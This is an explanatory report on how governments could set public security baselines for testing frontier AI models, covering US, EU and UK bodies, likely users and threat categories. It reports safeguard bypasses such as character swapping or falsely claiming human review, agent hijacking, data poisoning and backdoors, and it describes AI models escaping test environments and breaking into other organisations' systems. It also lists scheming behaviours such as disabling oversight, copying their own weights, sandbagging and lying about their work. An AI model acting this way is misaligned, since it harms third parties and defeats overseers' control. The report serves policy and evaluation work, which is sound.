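# Public baseline security evaluations for frontier AI models: what a government would measure and who would use the results

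## What a public security baseline is and which bodies could issue one

A public security baseline for AI models is a published minimum set of threats to test for, test methods and facts to report, which anyone can use to assess a model. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test these models, and each has chosen for itself what to make public. A bank or a hospital that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, or easy to subvert, still has no agreed set of tests to ask for.

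An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The evaluator gives the model tasks, or attacks it, under recorded conditions, then scores the outcome and draws a conclusion about an ability or a weakness. A model may well score higher on a hacking exercise if it has better tools or more attempts, so two evaluators can test the same model honestly and report different results. A baseline would fix enough of these conditions to make their results comparable.

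Policy debates often confuse a baseline with guidelines, technical standards, benchmarks and licences. A guideline is advice that an organisation can legally ignore. Most of what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes about AI is guidelines. A technical standard is a specification that the members of a standards body, many of them from industry, agree on, and it is exact enough that two inspectors should reach the same verdict on a product. In a 2026 report on how to judge AI standards, NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the urgent gaps and describes the American approach as led by the private sector. An American baseline would therefore need companies' agreement to become a standard, but NIST could issue one as a guideline by itself.

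A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Somebody still has to decide which scores are worrying. The draft behind NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers how to run such tests soundly, not how to make that decision. A licence is a permission that a developer must have before release. President Trump disclaimed any such requirement in the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A baseline can start as a guideline that includes benchmarks, and it becomes an obligation only if a legislature, a regulator or a buyer makes it one.

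### "Baseline" in ordinary computer security

The word "baseline" already has a settled use. NIST Special Publication 800-53B sets out three baselines, which are lists of minimum security controls for federal information systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. An agency rates its system, then adjusts the matching list to its circumstances. All three lists include managing user accounts, for instance, but only the moderate and high lists add automated tools for doing so. A companion volume explains how an assessor checks each control. NIST's drafts on protecting sensitive unclassified information in systems outside the government also put the requirements in one document and the assessment procedures in another.

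Much of this would suit AI models, including the public lists and the demands that rise with the stakes. But a model's abilities are harder to assess than an organisation's controls. A control is something an organisation does, and an assessor can see whether the organisation does it. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack comes out of training without anyone installing it, sometimes to the developer's surprise, and an evaluator who fails to find it may have used a weak test. An AI baseline would have to specify how hard an evaluator must try, which a list of controls can mostly leave out.

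### Two meanings of "model security"

In one sense of the phrase, the model is what needs protecting. Thieves may want to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Saboteurs may plant bad data in its training, and users may trick it with crafted inputs. The draft guidance in NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) covers this kind of security. So does NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems, and on AI agents in particular, and defences against them.

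In the other sense, security means protecting the world from what the model can do or what people can do with it. The official remit of the US government's AI testing centre covers both senses, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to help develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

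The two senses overlap when an attack on a model harms someone else. A person who talks a model out of refusing to write malware has attacked the model, but the victim is whoever the malware is used against. Similarly, in agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a model with tools, acting on a user's behalf) reads and follows them against its user's wishes.

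Evaluators therefore run two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what harmful or security-relevant work a model can do or help a person do. Attack-resistance tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold, or how well an agent keeps to its task, when someone tries to subvert it. An evaluator can run both with access to the model and its safeguards. Neither can show whether the developer's network is secure against theft of the model's weights, so a baseline made up of model tests would have to leave that to an audit of the company. The audit still depends partly on the tests, because the theft of a more dangerous model would matter more.

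### The bodies and their powers

In autumn 2026, US agencies began to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The change renames offices and documents, but they still deal with the same kind of system.

| Body | Power over developers | Methods it publishes | Results it publishes |
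|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST | None; it tests by voluntary agreement | Guidance and drafts for comment | Some reports on single models, until summer 2026 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models count as "covered"; developers take part voluntarily | Security guidance, but not its classified model tests | None from those tests |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None; it can bind civilian federal agencies | Security guidance | None on models |
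| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | None; it tests by agreement | Research, guidance and testing software | Selected results and reports on trends |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers under the EU's AI Act | Rules and a code of practice | No duty to publish its findings on a model |
| International network of institutes | None | Joint guidance for evaluators | Occasional joint exercises |

The NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, is in the table because of the June order. The order provides for a classified process to measure how capable models are at cyber operations, and the agency's director then decides which ones are "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to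 catch a mistake. NIST has only a consulting role in the process. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nonetheless expected the testing centre to play a meaningful part in reviews, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so it could not order a developer to run a test, but it can issue public advice. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The practices are not model tests, but the document is a useful precedent because an intelligence agency, a standards institute and a civilian cybersecurity agency agreed on one unclassified text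 addressed to developers.

Only the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has direct legal power over the developers of these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and impose fines. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice also agree to assess their most capable models for named risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to send the Office a report on each one. The code is arguably closer to a baseline than any single American document, but it lets developers choose most of the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable, so two developers can comply and still produce results that can't be compared.

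The international network, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until recently, works mainly on making evaluations comparable. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are neither the developer nor the customer. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability and decide what to log. The network built it on NIST's benchmark guidance, so American methods already reach other countries through it. China is not a member, which limits the reach of anything the network agrees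 on, because many of the strongest freely downloadable models are Chinese.

### The US testing centre, from 2023 to 2026

The testing centre at NIST is the obvious American candidate to write a baseline, but its position is also the least secure among the American bodies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but testing remained central to the centre's listed tasks. CAISI was to write guidelines with the rest of NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations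 and look for backdoors in foreign systems. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. CAISSI's present remit repeats this list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A month later, the White House gave CAISI more work in the *2025 AI Action Plan*. NIST, including CAISI, was to publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. CAISI was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations. The plan also gave it a role in protecting American AI developers from theft, in standards for high-security data centres, and in a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats. *America's AI Action Plan*, the official outline of the same document, has a separate heading on keeping the government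 at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The plan also suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Regulators could hardly do that openly if the courts and the companies they regulate could not see the tests and thresholds.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Specialists from other agencies can take part,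 and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

Developers frequently hand over a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The government needs to know whether a model could help with an attack if someone later found a way round its refusals, and an evaluator learns little about that from a model that refuses. Evaluators test the safeguards separately. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes how the centre's earlier work with Anthropic exposed tricks that got past the company's safety mechanisms, such as swapping characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses. Under the arrangement, the centre is supposed to find problems and the developer decides what to do about them. CAISI had no power of its own to hold a model back, and SecureWorld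 pointed out that the centre also lacked permanent legal standing.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the centre's position then got worse. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently begun supervising it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology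 news site, of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry matters more for a baseline, because buyers and foreign governments will rely on an issuer's tests only if they believe it would publish an unwelcome result.

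### What is public in December 2026

Testing methods are the most developed. Besides the benchmark guidance and the classification of attacks, there is a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. CAISSI still publishes guidance on how to test, so the claim that it has stopped publishing holds only for its reports on named models.

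Not all of NIST's public work supports a common minimum. Its TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), offers a four-stage method for each organisation to build evaluations that suit its own objectives. This may suit a hospital choosing a scheduling assistant, but it would not let anyone compare two frontier models' ability to break into a network unless the organisations testing them also shared a core of identical tests.

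Some test material is kept secret so that developers cannot train models on it, which makes a high score more likely to reflect real ability. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST grades models on its own exclusive data.

The results CAISI released in 2026 include assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is in NIST's list of updates, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI could test them without the developers' permission. Little is public about most of the 40-odd evaluations in CAISI's May announcement beyond how many there were.

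Thresholds are the largest gap. No US agency has published the test result at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. No US body has published a single document that lists the threats, the tests for each, the levels that matter and the facts an evaluator must report. An independent evaluator can therefore follow NIST's advice on running a test and get a reproducible score, but have no official US figure to compare it with.

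## Who would use the baseline, and for which decisions

A test is worth running only if a different result would lead someone to act differently. *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, a 2026 paper by the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), starts from this premise. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests and run more in-depth ones only if the light tests find a signal.

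Deciding what to measure is fairly simple when one evaluator works for one client, but a public baseline has many users who make different decisions. A developer about to release a model wants to know whether it could help a novice make a nerve agent. A bank that plans to let the same model read customers' emails needs to know how often instructions hidden in an email would make the model give away account details, and has little use for the nerve agent result.

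| User | Decision | Evidence needed | What a published baseline adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards | Capability tests without safeguards; attack-resistance tests with them | A minimum that outsiders can also hold rivals to |
| Government agency buying a model | Whether to buy it, and which data and tools to connect | Attack-resistance tests on work like the agency's own | Wording ready to go into a contract |
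| Outside evaluator or auditor | Whether to endorse a developer's safety claims | Access to the model, test records, and a definition of passing | A definition that the client did not write |
| Bank or infrastructure operator | How much an agent may do alone; how fast to strengthen defences | Hijacking tests; capability tests of models that attackers can get | Evidence that a small operator could not produce |
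| State regulator | Whether a developer has kept its published commitments | The commitments, and results to compare with them | A fixed reference for vague promises |
| Foreign regulator | Whether to demand more tests or restrict a model | Results with enough detail to compare across borders | Shared terms and less duplicate testing |

Developers already know more about their own models than a baseline could tell them. They also start making decisions before public release, because staff use new models first. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes how the company added a compulsory check on its Astra model's alignment (whether the model pursues what people intend) before more employees could use it. He also concedes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks. A developer would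 therefore gain mainly from seeing its competitors meet the same minimum. If a rival can skip an expensive test of biological capability and nobody can tell from its report, the more careful company pays for a test that the rival avoids.

INESIA asks which result would change the decision, which is an awkward question for developers. A company that hasn't written down its answer beforehand can explain away almost any score.

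A common test report could also save work for developers, especially those that answer to several regulators. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* distinguishes the company's Preparedness Framework, which guides how it manages the most serious risks, from a public governance document written around specific regulatory obligations. It presents Appia, a shared-standards effort, as a way to make such practices work across organisations and jurisdictions. A developer could use the same test report for both documents.

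Banks and infrastructure operators need attack-resistance tests, preferably of the whole system, to decide how much to let an agent do without human approval. A model that ignores hidden instructions in a laboratory may behave differently once a bank connects it to payment software. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written a paper on this problem for the international network, covering realistic test environments and the choice of metrics.

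Operators deciding how quickly to strengthen their own defences need capability results even for models they may never buy. If a freely downloadable model becomes able to find and exploit flaws in common industrial software, a water utility has reason to make repairs sooner, whether or not it uses AI. Few utilities could test models for this ability themselves, so public results may matter most for this decision.

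### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST cannot compel companies to follow its guidance, but other bodies have made some of it compulsory. For example, NIST wrote requirements for protecting sensitive unclassified information on contractors' systems, and the Defense Department put them into its contracts, so suppliers had to meet them to keep the business. For years most suppliers assessed their own compliance. The department came to doubt those assessments and began to phase in certification, with accredited outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work.

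The *2025 AI Action Plan* would have the government contract only with developers of frontier language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A security clause could work the same way and would be easier to check. An agency could ask for a baseline report on the exact version of the model on offer, and state in advance which results would rule the model out or keep it away from certain data. A seller that refused would lose the contract, so the clause would have no effect on developers that do not want federal business, including most of the Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

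Bank examination is less prescriptive. In November 2026 the federal regulator of national banks issued a framework that its examiners may use to review banks' use of AI. It has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and independent challenge, and most of its language is permissive. A bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and the method for sorting uses into risk tiers is "illustrative". Examiners should look for what AI adds to existing categories of risk, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. Banks still have reason to take an examiner's questions seriously, because the same agency supervises everything else they do. When an examiner asks about a vendor's model, a bank with a report against a federal baseline is probably better placed than one with only the vendor's assurances.

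The bank would still have to combine the baseline score with its own account of what the model can access. Under the framework, the risk of a use may depend on its potential consequences, how much authority the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. The framework's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

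Some laws refer to outside standards directly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could say that it had considered a NIST baseline and adopted half of it. But it must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A NIST baseline would therefore bind a developer in California only to the extent that the developer included it in its framework.

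Other states are moving in the same direction. Lehane writes that OpenAI has supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, and wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later turn into national law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". But OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* opposed states conducting highly technical reviews, arguing that federal experts have the resources and the access to classified systems. A published baseline would suit this division of labour, since a state could require a report without running any of the tests.

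The EU has the strongest legal basis for using the baseline. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until a harmonised European standard exists, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who met that standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, so a NIST document could not become one by itself.

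The baseline could still affect what European officials expect. Signatories of the code promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that ran only the baseline tests would probably fall short of that standard, and one that skipped them would have to explain the omission to officials.

### The White House Accord and its outside audits

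The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent American commitment to outside checks, is not backed by law. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories differ from the developers in CAISI's testing programme. Microsoft agreed in May to have its models tested but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers in the programme that month.

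Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
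3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The language on hacking follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

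Mascellino's account of the Accord mentions no criteria for the outside audit, such as qualifications for auditors, tests for them to run or a definition of an effective control. Two companies could hire auditors of very different rigour and both say that they had complied. An auditor can also confirm that a company runs its hacking test before every release without asking whether the test is hard enough to reveal a dangerous model. A baseline would give the auditor a minimum to compare the company's test with.

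*AISN #83*, from the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, describes the commitments as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* sums this up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026).

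The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The meetings could have legal effects before then, because any practices the six companies agree on would have a fair claim to be "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53. If NIST publishes no baseline, the developers may end up writing the standard that their own frameworks refer to.

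### OpenAI's case for common measurements

At least one signatory had asked for more than self-policing a few weeks earlier. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national regulation that depends on a model's capabilities and covers only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. The regulation would include common testing and independent assessment. Industry-led standards would complement the law, and the companies could start on them without waiting for Congress. Lehane also wanted governments to agree on how to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and on when development should slow or stop.

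OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, took the argument abroad. The company wants the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and national industry bodies and building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

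- progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of developing their successors, and how much autonomous research already happens inside a company;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- incidents, with common severity levels and shared ways to track and report them.

Only part of OpenAI's list belongs in a security baseline. The list has no separate entry for helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which have been government testers' main concern so far. Its incident scale is the closest match, and governments may need such a scale soon. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had just discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify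 the other of AI incidents that reach national security risk levels. Such a dialogue would be hard to run unless both governments roughly agreed on what counts as a serious incident.

OpenAI wrote that its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is compatible with Lehane's request for binding American rules, because countries can agree on how to measure something and disagree about what to do with the result. A baseline would likewise standardize the measurements and leave their use to each government. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since a developer that helps design the measurements learns early what will score well. This is a reason for someone else to design them, though not a reason to reject common measurements.

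### Who is qualified to test

Rival developers have raised the same worry about a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July, calling for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because specialists and computing power are expensive. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

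For now, developers mostly choose their own outside testers. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Assessors inside a company can learn things that customers can't learn from using the finished product. But OpenAI selected them, and readers of their reports have no official way to tell whether another developer's assessors are as good.

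*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign an auditor to each AI developer that opts in, so that developers don't choose their own. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys and medicines, and argue that people would not simply take the makers' word that these are safe. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them directly, and participating developers would pay fees to finance the audits. An auditor would have less reason to please the company it was examining, because that company could not reward it with the next contract.

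Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to a government tester partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. They expect neutral technical oversight by such agencies to erode as a result. A president who can pressure an agency that tests models can also pressure one that accredits testers. But the clearinghouse would probably still be harder to influence in any single case, because a private firm would hold the result and officials would have to silence the firm as well.

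Opt-in fees are the weaker part of the design because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join, unless a law or a large buyer requires it. Assigning auditors also goes further than financial auditing, one of the memo's comparisons, where listed companies choose and pay their auditors under a public board's supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had the Securities and Exchange Commission study a similar scheme for assigning credit rating agencies, but the commission never adopted it. Assigning auditors is harder still in AI because few organisations can test for chemical weapons risks or advanced hacking. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors without considering their expertise could send a chemistry evaluation to a firm with no chemists. Gomez's complaint was about the laboratories' own body, but it would also apply here if the companies paying the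 fees helped shape the accreditation standards.

Auditors can be accredited only if there is a standard to accredit them against. In cryptography, NIST has long published a standard for the software and hardware that encrypt data. Private laboratories accredited through a NIST programme test products against it, and federal agencies must use validated products to protect sensitive information. Each laboratory can show that it is competent because the standard defines the test. AI auditors have no equivalent standard yet. Signatories of the EU code agree in most cases to use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, with expertise in the risk concerned, skill in testing models and suitable information security. Signatories can proceed without one if they search early and find none.

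California may get further. By September its legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which covers the registration and independence of AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both, although it would prefer federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. A baseline could help either government by including a few practice evaluations with known answers, which prospective assessors would have to reproduce before anyone relied on their judgement.

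### Whether a voluntary baseline would stay voluntary

Many developers would support a baseline only if it did not become a permit requirement. On paper they have little to fear, since the June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists collaboration between government and the private sector and reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

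Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reached a different conclusion in its October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 12 June, within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that saw this may well treat the next government request as an instruction, whatever the order's terms on licences.

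Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The order sets up a voluntary testing process, but the power that was used to stop Anthropic comes from export control law, which long predates the order. That power would be the same whether or not a baseline was published. The disagreement is about how officials would use the baseline. They could cite a poor result as grounds for restricting a model, in which case a test meant to inform buyers would determine whether they could buy the model at all. Defence contracts show the risk, because NIST's requirements for contractors also began as guidance.

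Unpublished criteria are worse for developers, though. A company that has to withdraw a model cannot easily contest the decision if it doesn't know which result prompted it, and its competitors cannot tell what to avoid. With a public baseline, the company could argue that the government ran the test badly or treated a rival with the same score more leniently. The issuing body could also state in the document that no result has legal consequences by itself, and that any agency wanting to attach them must do so through its own public rules. An official could still make a private request by phone, but the company could challenge it more easily.

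## Choosing which threats to measure

Once a government body knows who will use a baseline, it has to decide which threats the baseline should cover. Every extra threat makes an assessment slower and more expensive, but leaving one out could make a dangerous model look ordinary. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

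### Four groups of threats

Agencies, developers and campaigners have proposed a great many threats, but nearly all of those that concern security belong to one of four groups.

Dangerous help is help a model can give someone who wants to cause harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. For example, a novice might get further towards growing a dangerous pathogen with a model's advice than with textbooks and a search engine.

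Attacks on a model or agent make it behave in ways that its developer or user did not intend. Someone may get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse (a safeguard bypass), or hijack an agent with instructions planted in a web page. Attackers can also act earlier by poisoning the training data, which means adding material that teaches the model unwanted behaviour. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code except when a prompt contains a particular company's name.

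Someone who steals a model's weights has a private copy of the model. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses that copy or shut off access to it, and the thief can retrain it to remove its refusals.

Unauthorised actions are harmful things an agent does without being told to, such as breaking into another company's server to get something useful for its task.

The same event can belong to different groups, depending on who wanted it. Suppose an agent empties a customer's bank account. If the agent's user is a thief who asked for this, the model has given dangerous help. If the thief hid the request in an email the agent read, the thief has attacked the agent. If nobody asked and the agent moved the money to complete some other task, the action was unauthorised. Each case needs a different test, and a bank would respond to each differently.

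The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA gives the most useful official definition of an unauthorised action. In a "control incident", one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. These limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, the three agencies would therefore not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

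The agencies distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An agent that makes a payment or moves industrial machinery without permission has caused a control incident even if it didn't hack anything.

Some events are both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

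The agencies wrote their definition for people dealing with events that have already happened, but an evaluator needs to know which behaviours to look for beforehand. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) lists eight, including disabling oversight, trying to copy what the model believes are its own weights, deliberately underperforming and secretly using a restricted tool. Lying about its work is also on Apollo's list, but it would not necessarily cause a control incident, because the model might not break any limit its operator set. A government that adopted the agencies' definition for its baseline would have to decide whether such behaviour counts as a warning sign or a failure.

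### What existing lists cover

The White House's June order covers the fewest threats because its classified tests assess only cyber capabilities. The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have agencies set public hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

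| List | Dangerous help | Attacks on the model or agent | Theft of weights | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Cyber only | Not assessed | Only a duty to protect models shared with the government | Not assessed |
| CAISSI's remit | Cyber, biological, chemical | Security of AI systems; backdoors in foreign systems | No model test | Not named, though CAISSI helped to define control incidents |
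| EU code of practice | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Part of testing safeguards, not a separate risk | Separate security commitments | Loss of control |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Cyber and weapons of mass destruction | Examiners check protection from misuse | Examiners check protection from theft | Loss of control |

The order's scope suits the decisions it sets up. Developers may give the government early access to a covered model, and the two then choose trusted partners, who use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Hacking ability is the obvious thing to measure for that purpose, but the result would not help a foreign regulator worried about biological weapons or a company choosing an agent to handle its invoices.

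Harmful manipulation falls outside the four groups because it concerns what people believe or do rather than a weapon or a computer system. Developers subject to EU rules still have to consider it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the code's four subjects and covers the company's security in a separate chapter. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, has published an example framework, based mainly on the code, that any developer can copy. METR warns that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. A government that borrowed the code's list would still need to judge how much each threat matters.

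China's list is much wider. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and secondary effects on the wider world. One of its principles is preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers risk management for agents. The list suits a policy for the whole economy but would be far too broad for a minimum set of tests.

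### How NIST classifies attacks

A baseline can take its vocabulary for attacks on models and agents from the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and UK AISI. Comments on the draft are due by 18 December 2026.

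The earlier edition, NIST (2025), uses the same hierarchy and shows how it works in practice. The main division by stage is between attacks during training, such as poisoning, and attacks on a model already in use. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, extract private information, or get around restrictions on its use. Capability means what the attacker can access or change. Some attackers control part of the training data or the model itself, while others can only send the model questions or alter a document it will read later. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the model's inner workings ("white-box" attacks) to only its inputs and outputs ("black-box" attacks).

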